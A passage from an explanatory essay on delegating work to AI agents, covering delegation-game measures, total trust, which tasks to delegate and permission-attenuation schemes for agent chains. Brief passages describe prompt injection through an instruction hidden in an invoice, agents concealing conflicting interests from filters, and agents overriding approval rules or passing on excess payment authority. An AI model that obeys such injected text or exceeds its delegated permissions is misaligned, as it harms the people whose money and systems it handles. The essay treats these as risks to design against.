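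Inside the square brackets, *W*eq − *W*err is the loss from individual mistakes and (1 − CC)(*W*max − *W*eq) is the loss from failing to cooperate. Both are in units of the agents' utility, and *r* converts them into units of the principals' utility. For the two cars with like-minded passengers, misalignment and mistakes cause no loss, *r* is 1, and the loss from failing to cooperate is 1. The limit is therefore 1, which is exactly what the passengers lose.

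*R* covers what Sourbut and colleagues call calibration. An agent can have exactly its principal's preferences and still put them on a different scale, which matters when several agents weigh their preferences against one another. Suppose, in the example of the director and the manager, that paying today is worth $1,000 to the director but gives the manager a 5% chance of losing $48,000, an expected cost of $2,400. Waiting is then better for the two of them together by $1,400. Now suppose the director's agent gives 10 points to paying today and 0 to waiting, while the manager's agent gives 6 points to waiting and 0 to paying. Each agent ranks the options as its principal does. But if the agents cooperate perfectly and choose the option with the most points, they pay today, because paying gets 10 points and waiting gets 6.

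The result is Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither person could do better without the other doing worse. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned and capable agents always achieve a Pareto-optimal result. But they achieve the highest total for the principals only if the ratio of an agent's scale to its principal's is the same for every pair. Here a point represents $100 of the director's money but $400 of the manager's. *R* is zero if the ratios are equal or if the agents all want the same thing. In real companies the ratios could easily differ, for instance because the director wrote a more insistent prompt.

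A separate result, Proposition 7, covers losses that no agent could prevent. If each passenger could have the autobahn alone, average welfare would be 6, but the best possible outcome gives 4. The gap of 2 comes from the conflict between the passengers, so adding a lane to the autobahn might close it. Proposition 7 limits how wide the gap can be, and the limit rises as collective alignment falls. Here the limit is about 2.8.

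The bound can be too loose to be useful. With the passengers' original tastes, sending two cars on A lowers their average welfare by 2.5, and even the worst of the four outcomes would lower it by only 3.5. The formula in Theorem 1 gives a limit of about 4.3, which is correct but rules out none of the outcomes. I would use the theorem to identify possible sources of the loss, since anyone who wants to know its size will usually have to calculate or measure it directly.

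### What the experiments found

Sourbut and colleagues used randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each to test how the four measures relate to the principals' welfare. They varied one measure from 0 to 1 while holding the others at 0.9, generated 25 games at each step, and recorded the principals' average welfare. Welfare rose with each measure. They judged that alignment mattered more than capability in these small games, and attributed this to how easy it is to coordinate when there are so few outcomes. Under otherwise ideal conditions, collective alignment set the upper limit on the principals' welfare.

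Further runs used up to about 1,000 outcomes and other fixed values between 0 and 1. The overall pattern held, but the bounds became looser in larger games and when the fixed measures were low. The simulations that varied the measures covered only agents that pick definite actions, because no available solver could find all the randomised near-equilibria. They also included no language models, so they don't show how language models behave.

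The other experiments tested how well an observer could estimate the four measures from a limited sample of play, in 100 random games with 10 to 10,000 outcomes. Alignment was far easier to infer than capability. To judge capability, the observer has to compare what the agents did with what they could have done, but agents of fixed ability may never reveal the alternatives. The observer also needs to see the agents acting both alone and together, because skill at one doesn't imply skill at the other.

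Even then, the proposed estimates are only upper limits. The estimate of collective capability divides the lowest welfare observed by the highest. If the two cars always meet on the autobahn, the observer sees an average of 3 every time and computes a limit of 1, although the true score is 0. If they occasionally split up by chance, the limit falls to ¾, which is still far from 0.

The favorable result about alignment relies on the strong assumption that the observer sees both the agent's and the principal's payoffs for every outcome in the sample. A manager may be able to say how good a payment run was, but nobody can directly observe the batch agent's payoff, and it isn't obvious that a language model has a stable one. Inferring the payoff from the agent's choices would bring back the problem of separating alignment from capability, because an agent that chooses badly may have the wrong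 goal or may just be bad at pursuing the right one.

### Fifty agents on two roads

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that competent agents acting rationally for their principals can produce poor collective outcomes. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) ran an experiment that closely resembles the car example in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, but their agents did not act rationally. They had 50 agents, all running on the same small GPT model, choose between two identical roads over 60 rounds. Travel time on each road was 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on it, so an even split meant 60 minutes for everyone.

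When Ezaki and colleagues gave agents a daily message naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, travel averaged 64 minutes. The average rose to 95 minutes when they added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the same tip and might crowd onto that road. Nearly all the agents stayed on the busy road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it.

On a day when 47 agents took one road and three took the other, each of the 47 spent 95.2 minutes travelling and would have spent 26.4 if it alone had switched. Unlike in the two-car example, then, the outcome wasn't a Nash equilibrium, and by Sourbut and colleagues' formula each of the 47 scores zero for individual capability that day. Retraining these agents to bargain would be the wrong fix, but treating them differently from one another did help. In groups of 20, warning five agents and giving the rest the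 previous day's travel times brought the average to 65 minutes, against 71 when nobody got the warning and 95 when everybody did.

The size of the effect depends on the model. Two other model families shifted in the same direction without settling on one road, and so did the original model when it was allowed to reason first. Twelve all-human groups, by contrast, stayed close to an even split, and in mixed groups people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five humans, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the humans 44. The group's average was about 71, an improvement on 95, but all of the remaining delay above an hour fell on the agents. In a real city, it would fall on the people those agents were driving. Average welfare is therefore a poor measure if one cares who bears the harm of a failure.

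### Several principals with one agent

In a delegation game, each principal has their own agent, which makes every decision for them. Sourbut and colleagues suggest that future work drop the one-to-one pairing and let principals act too. Researchers have since made progress on both, mostly in separate models.

The director and the manager might well share a single agent. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models that case as choosing the action with the highest weighted sum of the users' utilities, subject to hard rules about whose instructions take precedence and who may see what. This makes the calibration problem explicit, since somebody has to choose the weights. The paper tests 26 models on cases where the rules already settle the answer, such as a chief executive ordering a halt to model development while an engineer asks to continue. Leading models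 often failed to keep their priorities stable when users conflicted. One likely reason is that the interfaces had no separate role for each user, so everyone's messages reached the model under a single user role, distinguished only by labels in the text.

Economists have studied shared agents for longer. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), principals with sufficiently similar interests can pay the agent's costs jointly, and each does at least as well as it would by controlling the agent alone. If their interests are nearly opposite, the result resembles an auction, in which one principal takes control and overpays. The director and the manager disagree about one invoice and agree about the other 119, so the first case probably applies to them. But these results assume that the agent responds to payment.

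### Principals who act

Real principals choose how to describe their preferences to an agent, whereas a delegation game assumes the preferences are simply handed over. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) works out when principals have a reason to give a misleading description. The most a principal can gain from one is the difference, in value to the principal, between what the agent does after an honest description and the best action that any description could have led it to take. Honesty is therefore optimal only if an honest description already leads the agent to take that best action.

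Suppose a bidding agent has a safety rule that caps its bids at 40% of the value its principal reports, when the best bid would be half the true value. A principal who values an item at $100 should report $125 so that the agent bids $50. Dube imposed a cap of this kind on language models from five providers, and with all of them, principals who reported honestly earned less than they could have. This makes it harder to measure individual alignment by comparing an agent's behaviour with its instructions, because the instructions may already contain a correction for the agent's faults.

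Principals can also set incentives for their agents, and when several do so at once there may be no stable result. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (Roberson, 2026) builds on a 1982 example in which a tiny change in one principal's incentive scheme can stop another's from working, so no exact equilibrium exists. Roberson proves that, under broad conditions, an approximate equilibrium does exist if each scheme may leave its agents some small average gain from disobeying. Collective capability uses an equilibrium as its baseline, so a version in which principals also design the incentives might have to use an approximate one.

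### Adding a way to ask

A delegation game does not model escalation, because the agents choose once, simultaneously, and the principals cannot reply. Adding an "ask" action would require a second stage, in which the principal answers and the agent then acts, and a payoff penalty for taking up the principal's time. The principal would also need private information that the agent lacks, because otherwise the answer could not help the agent.

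*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) includes such an action and a human who chooses whether to oversee the agent, but it models only one human and one agent. With several principals, asking may not help. Suppose each car can ask its passenger which road to take. The autobahn is the better choice for each passenger whatever the other car does, so both passengers answer "A", and the cars end up in the same traffic jam after taking up both passengers' time. An agent can fix a control problem by asking its own principal, but fixing a cooperation problem requires asking someone who can bind both sides or having the principals talk to each other. For the disputed invoice, that might mean asking the chief financial officer, or putting the director and the manager in the same conversation.

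### Adding a second level

Delegation games also have no sub-agents, while Rauba and colleagues include sub-agents but only one principal agent at the top. Adding a second level to delegation games would require a utility function for each agent in the chain, all defined over the same outcomes. Individual alignment would then extend quite naturally, because the direct distance between two points is never more than the distance through a third. If the manager and the lead agent have an alignment of 0.9, and so do the lead agent and the batch agent, then the manager and the batch agent have at least 0.8. Five such hand-offs guarantee only about 0.5. These are worst cases, since errors in different directions partly cancel. The calculation also covers only what the agents want and leaves out what they have been told.

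Two groups of researchers have modelled the incentives along a chain of delegation. In one model, *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2025), a principal deals with an agent only through a delegate, and can restrict the menus of contracts that the delegate may offer. If the principal could communicate directly with everyone, the agent would only need to find honesty worthwhile on average, without knowing what the delegate knows. Under delegation, the choice of menu can reveal the delegate's information, so honesty must be worthwhile for the agent whatever the delegate knows. The extra level limits what the principal can achieve only through this stricter requirement, which also applies to the agent's willingness to take part. Sometimes the principal loses nothing. But if the delegate and the agent jointly own an asset, no set of permitted menus can ensure that it always goes to whoever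 values it most. For a department that buys on an organisation's behalf and tends to overspend, the best rule under some assumptions is to set a maximum price for each quantity and let the department choose freely within those limits. A company could give a purchasing agent a similar mandate.

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2025), in *Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers*, model delegation with any number of levels. Each player is an agent to the one above and a principal to those below, and can pay those directly below to take a recommended action. Suppose a sub-agent gets 5 from a quick check of an invoice and 3 from a thorough one, while the thorough check is worth an extra 4 to the lead agent. A payment of just over 2 persuades the sub-agent to do the thorough check, and the total value rises from 5 to 7. They prove that such payments can steer self-interested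 players throughout the tree towards the actions with the highest total value. They assume that players respond to payment, see what their direct sub-agents did, and don't manipulate each other.

None of these models combines several principals, several levels and a way for agents to ask questions. Modeling the vendor payments requires all three once the director gets involved. If the batch agent has doubts about the disputed invoice, it could ask the lead agent, the manager or the director, and each might give a different answer.

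## Deciding which tasks to delegate to an imperfectly aligned agent

The manager could avoid the argument over the $48,000 invoice by handling it personally and delegating the other 119. People often delegate selectively, and to agents who don't share all their aims. An investor may hire an adviser despite disliking the fee, because the adviser's knowledge is worth more. A high alignment score isn't enough reason to delegate, because an agent with perfect values and poor information can do worse than a well-informed one with slightly different values.

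Economists have studied this trade-off for decades. Bengt Holmström analysed a principal who cannot pay the agent for results but can restrict the agent's options. Roughly, the closer their preferences, the more options the principal should allow. In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control that goes to whoever has the information. A manager who approves every batch unread has only formal authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems, which can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off. In 2002, Wouter Dessein compared handing over a decision with asking the better-informed agent for advice. Handing it over can be better if the agent's bias is small, because a biased agent has a reason to slant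 its advice.

These models assume that the principal knows how biased the agent is, which is unrealistic for AI. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the principal as uncertain about the agent's *accuracy* (how good its beliefs are), *values* (how closely its aims match the principal's) and *reach* (which options and situations are open to it).

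### Trusting an agent with every decision

Suppose first that the agent shares the principal's values and has the same reach, so only its beliefs differ. The world is in state *a* or state *b*, which the principal thinks are equally likely. In state *a*, the agent is 80% confident of *a*. In state *b*, it is 90% confident of *b*. Someone has to bet on one of the states, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong.

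| True state | Agent's expected value from betting on *a* | Agent's expected value from betting on *b* | Result of delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | −0.6 | Agent bets on *a* and wins 1 |
| *b* | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.8 | Agent bets on *b* and wins 1 |

A principal who decides alone expects 0 from either bet, while delegating gives 1 for certain. The principal needs to know how the agent's beliefs vary with the truth, but doesn't need to see the beliefs themselves.

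Delegating to this agent is never worse for the principal than deciding alone. Suppose an optional bet wins 5 in *a* and loses 1 in *b*. The principal would accept it, for an expected gain of 2, but the agent would accept it only in *a*, which raises the expected gain to 2.5. If the bet instead wins 1 in *a* and loses 5 in *b*, the agent rejects it even in *a*. The principal would have rejected it too, so delegating loses nothing.

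Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, worked out what this kind of confidence requires. A principal *totally trusts* an agent if, for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*:

principal's estimate of *X*, on learning that the agent's estimate is at least *t* ≥ *t*

It has been proved that a principal is willing to delegate every decision to an agent with the same values if and only if the principal totally trusts it. Total trust requires, for example, that if a manager learns that the agent values paying an invoice at $400 or more, the manager's own estimate is then at least $400.

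One half of the proof shows how to construct, from any failure of total trust, a decision that the principal should not delegate. Suppose a manager who learned that the agent values paying an invoice at $400 would value it at only $300, and that the agent's other possible estimates are all below $350. If the choice is between paying the invoice and receiving a guaranteed $350, the agent pays the invoice when its estimate is $400 and takes the $350 otherwise. The manager expects paying the invoice in that case to be worth only $300, so the manager would do better by always taking the $350. The other half shows that whenever delegating a decision makes the principal worse off, total trust fails for some quantity.

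A principal can totally trust an agent without copying its opinions. In the two-state example, a principal who learned that the agent was 80% confident of *a* would become certain of *a*. Total trust is therefore possible in agents that doubt their own judgement, a case that was difficult for older theories of deference. The condition is still very demanding, because it is equivalent to expecting the agent's estimate of every quantity to be at least as accurate as one's own, by every reasonable measure of accuracy. If the two-state agent were 80% confident of the wrong state each time, the principal would lose 1 by delegating the original bet. Few people could rule out that an AI agent has this flaw on some subject.

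### When values differ

Herrmann and colleagues then let the agent's values, as well as its beliefs, differ from the principal's. In this case, the principal is willing to delegate everything only if the agent shares every strict preference between two acts that the principal would have after learning exactly what the agent believes and values, but nothing else about the world. This must hold for every combination of beliefs and values the agent might have.

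A single possible disagreement is enough for an agent to fail this test. Suppose the checking agent might be one of two kinds. One weighs fraud as the manager does, and the other cares more about avoiding late fees. The second kind would pay a doubtful invoice that the manager would hold. We can construct a choice in which paying and holding have the same result unless the agent is of the second kind. The agent's choice then matters only when it is wrong, so delegating it has negative expected value for the manager. The proof assumes that any two acts can be combined into a third, so such artificial choices are always available. Real payment runs don't include every choice one could construct, so failing the test is only weak evidence against delegating any particular job.

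The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values. The agent in the two-state example isn't, because in state *a* it assigns a 20% probability to state *b*, where its beliefs would be different. This uncertainty is how the principal could delegate everything to the agent and still disagree with its choice to reject a bet that would have won 1 in *a*.

### Delegating only some decisions

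A principal who delegates only one kind of decision can accept more disagreement with the agent. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a bet that wins 55 cents if it rains and loses 45 cents if it doesn't. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely, so taking the bet is worth five cents. The agent is either 60% or 40% confident of rain. The principal considers it far too underconfident, believing that it always rains when the agent is 60% confident and never rains when the agent is 40% confident. The agent would take the bet only when it is 60% confident, so the principal expects delegating to be worth 27.5 cents.

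Suppose instead that the bet wins $0.10 and loses $0.90. The agent would refuse it even when 60% confident, whereas a principal who knew that estimate would accept. Without the estimate, the principal would refuse too, so delegating is still no worse than deciding alone. If there is time, the principal could do better by asking for the agent's estimate and then deciding.

The agent in that example has the principal's values. In another example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob can decide for her after learning one amount that isn't in the box. If he had her values, this information would raise her average by 0.33, to 2.33. But opening the box also gives Bob a private gain of 4 or a private loss of 3, with equal probability. This misalignment distorts his choices and lowers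 Alice's average by 0.42, to 1.92, so she should narrowly prefer to decide for herself.

A principal may be able to avoid that loss by separating out the tasks on which its interests conflict with the agent's. Suppose the principal working alone succeeds at 60% of tasks, and each success is worth 100. Their interests coincide on 80% of tasks. The agent succeeds at 90% of those tasks and produces nothing of value on the 20% where their interests conflict.

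| Arrangement | Average value per task |
|---|---|
| The principal does everything | 0.6 × 100 = 60 |
| The agent does everything | 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72 |
| The principal keeps the conflicted tasks | 72 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 100 = 84 |

So delegating everything to this agent is worthwhile, even though its values are useless to the principal on one task in five. The principal does better still by keeping those tasks, if somebody can recognise them in advance. Suppose a filter holds back a share *h* of the conflicted tasks and a share *f* of the others. The average value is then 72 + 12*h* − 24*f*, so the filter helps only if *h* is more than twice *f*. A filter that catches 70% of the conflicted tasks and holds back 10% of the others gives 78. One that catches half and holds back 30% gives 70.8, which is worse than the 72 without a filter.

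The agent may also do active harm on conflicted tasks. If each one yields −100 for the principal instead of 0, delegating everything averages only 52, less than the principal gets alone. A perfect filter still gives 84, and the better of the two imperfect filters gives 72, which is well worth having. A filter therefore matters most when the agent can do serious damage. The agent is not the ideal party to run it, though, because it may have a reason not to report its conflicting interests. A rule about something visible, such as a change of bank account, is harder for the agent to get around.

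### How reach changes the calculation

Delegating to an agent with more access can help even if the agent is no wiser, because it faces different decisions. In Herrmann and colleagues' example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and values, and each gets a random box to open or leave shut. Alice's box comes from a set of three, worth 2, 0 and 0 on average if she decides sensibly. Bob's comes from a set of five: the same three, plus two worth 2.5 and 5. Alice averages about 0.67 if she acts alone and 1.9 if she delegates to Bob.

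By the same logic, a checking agent that can search company registers at any hour may be worth using even if its judgement is mediocre. But more access can also add risk. A batch agent that can release money could pay a fraudulent invoice, which an agent limited to drafting a file cannot do.

Herrmann and colleagues compare such cases with a score equal to the losses from mistakes minus the gains from correct decisions, so lower is better. The score treats a missed gain as a loss, so it can't be read as money. Bob beats Alice by 1.46 on the score but by only 1.23 in actual payoff. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that Alice would happily pay Bob a fee smaller than the margin between them. If the margin is the difference in scores, a fee of 1.30 would be below it but would leave her slightly worse off than deciding for herself. Anyone using the framework to set a fee should compare expected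 payoffs instead.

The principal also needs probabilities for the agent's beliefs and values, and for the decisions likely to come up. Herrmann and colleagues suggest learning from experience whether to delegate, using an algorithm that tries both delegating and not delegating, and increasingly favours whichever has produced better results. In preliminary simulations of small examples like these, it usually settled on the right choice. They tested no language models, and they acknowledge that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. The manager could use it to learn which agent formats spreadsheets best, but shouldn't use it to learn whether an agent is good at spotting fraud, since a failure could mean losing $48,000.

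### Whether trust passes down a chain

The manager may have good grounds for trusting the lead agent but know nothing about the checking agent. If the manager shares the lead agent's values and totally trusts it, the manager can still let it choose the checking agent. Choosing a sub-agent is a decision like any other, so the manager should expect the lead agent's choice to turn out at least as well as the manager's own.

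Dorst and colleagues' definitions imply the stronger result that total trust extends down a chain of any length. Suppose that, whatever the true state of the world, the lead agent would rather let the checking agent make every decision than fix on any option itself. The lead agent then always ranks letting the checking agent decide at least as high as the alternatives. The manager trusts the lead agent's ranking, and so should also prefer to let the checking agent decide. The same argument applies to each further agent in the chain.

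Trust limited to one subject doesn't pass down in this way. Suppose the manager trusts the lead agent about whether invoices match their purchase orders. That trust covers decisions whose results depend only on whether they match. The result of choosing a checking agent also depends on how good that agent is, which is a different subject. Suppose one checking agent is right 95% of the time and another 70%. The lead agent picks the better one only 40% of the time, perhaps because the worse one describes itself more impressively. The chosen agent will then be right 80% of the time on average, but the manager could have got 95% by always insisting on the better one. The theory is incomplete even for decisions within the subject, because Dorst and colleagues prove that willingness to delegate all decisions on a subject implies total trust on that subject, but only conjecture the converse.

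*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly distinguishes the ability to do a task from the ability to judge whether another agent can do it. It suggests that an agent that can't make this judgment consult an external verifier before passing on a task and its permissions.

The manager relies on the sub-agents whether or not the manager trusts them. *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* gives the example of an airline passenger who relies on the pilot, who relies on the ground crew. The passenger therefore relies on the ground crew too, knowingly or not, but doesn't necessarily trust them. *Why isn't trust transitive?*, which is about computer security, describes a related danger: someone you trust can effectively add to what you are trusting. Each time a lead agent starts a sub-agent, it adds to what the manager is trusting in this way.

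### Choosing tasks by their characteristics

A manager is unlikely to write down probabilities for an agent's possible values. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose looking at the task instead. They list eleven attributes: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much background and sensitive information the task needs) and subjectivity. Verifiability and reversibility are probably the most useful for deciding what to delegate. The agent's aims matter less when the manager can easily check the result, and a mistake does less harm when the manager can undo it. These two attributes might divide the vendor payments as follows.

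| Task | Can someone verify it? | Can someone undo it? | Possible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to its purchase order | Yes, by comparing the records | Yes | Delegate |
| Assemble the payment file | Yes, by comparing it with the list of invoices that passed | Yes, before submission | Delegate, with an automatic check |
| Decide whether a new bank account is genuine | Only with outside evidence, such as a call to a known number | Yes, until the money leaves | The agent gathers evidence and the manager decides |
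| Release the money | Yes, but only afterwards | Often not | Keep as a reserved action |

Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule they call contract-first decomposition, under which a lead agent delegates a task only if someone can verify the result. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent should keep splitting the task until someone can verify each part. This is a good default, but some tasks may not split that way. A lead agent can divide "is this supplier genuine?" into checks of the letterhead, the email address and the company register, but a careful fraudster may pass all three. Verifying the parts also doesn't verify the whole, as with the twenty $5,000 payments that were each within the limit.

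Delegating a task adds work, such as negotiating, writing the contract and checking the result. Short, predictable tasks with little at stake may not be worth delegating. For example, if a one-line program can add up a batch of numbers, a lead agent that hires another agent to do it wastes money.

For longer chains, they propose that each agent monitor the one below it and send a signed report up the chain. The manager would then check how well the lead agent monitors the batch agent, instead of watching the batch agent directly. The signature proves who wrote the report but not that it is true, so the scheme also relies on a trusted third party to certify the lead agent's monitoring.

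The framework depends on someone being able to assess all these attributes, along with each agent's abilities and track record. It has no common scale for them and no formula for weighing, say, high criticality against easy reversal, so two careful managers could divide the same job differently. Tomašev and colleagues support their proposals with research on human organisations and earlier AI systems, not with experiments showing that agents following the framework do better.

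### Delegating by degrees

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) describes a more mathematical method that adjusts delegation while the system is running. It replaces the choice of whether to delegate with a number, α. At α = 0 the sub-agent only makes recommendations, and at α = 1 it acts without review. In between, the system blends the sub-agent's action with a baseline. For example, if a sub-agent proposes putting 10% of a portfolio into one share, the baseline is 2.5% and α is 0.6, the system invests 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 7%.

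This suits investments better than vendor payments, since paying 60% of a suspicious invoice makes little sense. For payments, α would need another meaning, such as the share of invoices the agent may handle without review.

SBD sets α by solving two problems, one inside the other. The inner problem finds the delegation policy that minimises:

λ × safety loss + (1 − λ) × efficiency loss

Safety loss is the share of delegation decisions that are unsafe, and efficiency loss is how much is lost when tasks are done badly or not at all. In every situation, the probability of a safe decision must be at least 1 − δ, so δ = 0.05 allows at most 5% of decisions to be unsafe. The outer problem is to train a neural network to choose λ, the weight on safety. Sun intends the network to raise λ when risk rises, such as when a patient's condition worsens, so that the sub-agent gets less authority.

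As written, the outer problem doesn't ensure this, because the network's loss is the same weighted sum. Suppose leaving everything to a human has no safety loss and an efficiency loss of 0.3. If the network sets λ to 1 in every situation, its loss is 1 × 0 + 0 × 0.3 = 0, the lowest possible value, even though it ignores efficiency in routine situations as well as dangerous ones. A fixed measure of success that the network couldn't reweight would avoid this.

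One of Sun's three theoretical results is that a higher weight on safety never makes the policy less safe. The proof assumes that a higher weight never increases the average safety loss, which is nearly the same claim. It then extends the claim to every individual situation, but a policy can become safer on average while becoming more dangerous in a few cases. Another result is that a standard optimisation method converges to the best inner policy at a steady rate. This is a textbook result for smooth, bowl-shaped problems, and Sun concedes that a deep neural network may not produce such a problem.

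The third result divides responsibility along a delegation chain. Each agent's share is the product of the degrees of delegation down to that agent, multiplied by the fraction of authority it doesn't pass on. Suppose the manager delegates to the lead agent with α = 0.8, and the lead agent delegates to the batch agent with α = 0.5. The lead agent's share is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, and the batch agent's is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Sun says the agents' shares always add up to 1, but here they add up to 0.8, and the missing 0.2 presumably belongs to the manager. Sun also proves an upper limit on any one agent's share, which here is 1 − (1 − 0.8)² = 0.96, but no agent's share can exceed the 0.8 the manager delegated.

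A more serious problem is that the formula assigns no responsibility to an agent that delegates fully. If the lead agent leaves out the approval rule and passes the payment on with α = 1, its share is 0.8 × (1 − 1) = 0. The formula then assigns responsibility for the lead agent's mistake to the batch agent, which only followed its instructions.

SBD relies on experts to define a safe decision. In Sun's planned medical test, a decision is unsafe if the treatment conflicts with a recorded allergy, or if α is above 0.7 for a severely ill patient. The second condition builds the desired caution into the definition of safety. The framework also doesn't cover cases where delegating a task is safe but the sub-agent carries it out dangerously. The first version of the paper reports no experimental results, although in places it refers to convergence observed in all three planned test domains. Sun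 specifies tests on hospital, stock-market and student data, and says what would count as failure. For example, the framework fails in a domain if removing the outer problem changes the combined safety and efficiency score by less than 1%.

Engineers can use the cap on α without the rest of the theory. In the payment system, they could set α to 0 for any invoice with new bank details, so that the checking agent may recommend an action but the manager has to decide.

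## Writing down what each agent may do

Setting α to 0 for invoices with new bank details protects the company only if something other than the agents enforces it, because a model can overlook or override an instruction such as "never pay without approval". Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, therefore argues that a separate program should check every tool call. The mandate must be written in a form that program can compare with a proposed action. Computer scientists were working on such forms long before language models.

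### Who speaks for whom

Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, define a relation called "speaks for". If A speaks for B, anything A says counts as if B had said it. A lead agent that speaks for the manager could order the bank to release the money, and the bank would have to treat the order as the manager's own.

They also define weaker relations. The lead agent *quotes* the manager if it merely reports that the manager wants something. It acts *for* the manager if it also has proof, such as a signed certificate, that the manager delegated to it. A bank can choose to accept only requests backed by proof. In a chain, the batch agent acts for the lead agent, which acts for the manager. If the batch agent hasn't checked that the manager appointed the lead agent, or even that the manager exists, its request carries less authority under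 the logic.

Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum (2003), in *Delegation Logic*, consider it too coarse to delegate everything at once. In their language, a principal can delegate one kind of decision, to one party or to a group, and set how far the recipient may pass it on. For example:

Bank delegates approve(T) to threshold(2, [A, B, C, D])

This means the bank approves transaction T once any two of the four named parties approve it. A principal can also set a delegation depth. Depth 1 forbids the recipient from delegating further, and depth 2 allows one more hand-off.

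The designers of an earlier system had rejected numbered depths, partly because limiting the length of a chain doesn't limit its width. Li and colleagues saw no reason to give up control over depth because width is difficult to control. Both points apply to agents. A depth limit stops the batch agent from starting agents of its own, but the lead agent can still start twenty batch agents. Group rules have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues note that one person who is both an accountant and a manager can satisfy a rule requiring approval from an accountant and a manager. Two copies of one model could also satisfy a rule that requires two reviewing agents.

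### The confused deputy

A program can do damage with authority it legitimately holds. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The lecture slides *Confused Deputy* explain that the compiler could also write to the system's billing file, though ordinary users could not. If a user named the billing file for debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

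The compiler had authority from both the user and the administrator, and nothing tied each action to the right source. The remedy is a *capability*, an unforgeable reference to a particular resource that carries permission to use it. With capabilities, users would have had to give the compiler one for the output file, and they had none for the billing file.

The batch agent is in the compiler's position if it has its own login to the bank. A lead agent with no authority to release money could tell the batch agent to "submit" the batch, and the bank would check only the batch agent's login. An outsider could do the same by hiding an instruction in an invoice, an attack known as *prompt injection*. The batch agent should therefore have no standing login and should instead present the permission that came with its task.

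### Attenuation as an ordering

To state exactly the rule that authority can shrink but not grow along a chain, let a permission consist of *R*, the records and accounts an agent may touch; *A*, the kinds of action it may take; and *d*, the number of further hand-offs it may make. A sub-agent's permission is an attenuation of its delegator's if

*R*(sub-agent) ⊆ *R*(delegator), *A*(sub-agent) ⊆ *A*(delegator), and *d*(sub-agent) < *d*(delegator)

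where ⊆ means "contains nothing that is not also in". This is a simplified version of the rule in Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*. The relation carries over from one hand-off to the next. If the batch agent's permission lies within the lead agent's, and the lead agent's lies within what the manager granted, then the batch agent's lies within the manager's grant too. A program can therefore check each hand-off by itself and still protect the whole chain.

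Suppose the lead agent misreads the job and tries to give the batch agent the power to release money.

| | Manager's own authority | Manager's grant to the lead agent | What the lead agent tries to pass on | What the rule allows the batch agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records and accounts | All supplier accounts | This month's invoices and Friday's batch | Checked invoices and Friday's batch | Checked invoices and Friday's batch |
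| Actions | Read, draft, request approval, release | Read, draft, request approval | Read, draft, release | Read, draft |
| Further hand-offs | No limit | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The batch agent cannot release money, whatever its instructions say. The same rule would have helped the user who authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. If *R* had contained only those three names, the program would have blocked any other deletions.

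Muruaga's system handles the excess request by granting only the permissions that the delegator holds and the sub-agent's role calls for, so the batch agent would start work without the extra power. DelegateGuard refuses the hand-off altogether. Refusal interrupts the work, but it reveals the lead agent's mistake before the batch agent has done anything.

Attenuation does not solve the problem of the twenty copies, because together they can pay out $100,000 even when every hand-off obeys the rule. Muruaga adds budgets, including one for irreversible actions, and makes each agent inherit the amount that agents above it have already used. He proves that the set of resources an agent can reach then never grows from one hand-off to the next. But the proof covers only a single chain of hand-offs, and twenty sub-agents working in parallel need a shared running total. *Authorization Architectures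 for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists limits on such combined effects among the main unsolved problems.

### Kinds of delegation

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes a framework that adds agents to a company's existing access rules without rewriting them. It distinguishes six types of delegation, some of which a designer can combine.

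| Type | Example from the vendor payments |
|---|---|
| Full | The lead agent may do whatever the manager may do |
| Scoped | The lead agent may use only this month's invoices and Friday's batch |
| Conditional | The permission holds only inside the company's network |
| Temporal (a special case of conditional) | The permission expires at 5 p.m. on Friday |
| Depth-bounded | The lead agent may start a batch agent, which may not start others |
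| Group | The delegation takes effect once both the manager and the finance director have approved it |

Anyone who moves rules between systems should check how each system counts depth. Ibrahim and Li use 0 to mean "no further hand-offs", while Li and colleagues use 1.

The framework stores people, agents and resources as a network of relations. An agent may use a resource only if it has an active session in the part of the organisation that the resource belongs to, and a chain of valid delegations links it to a human who may use the resource. Ibrahim and Li prove that every permission an agent gets meets both conditions, so if the manager withdraws the only delegation behind a permission, every agent further down the chain loses that permission too.

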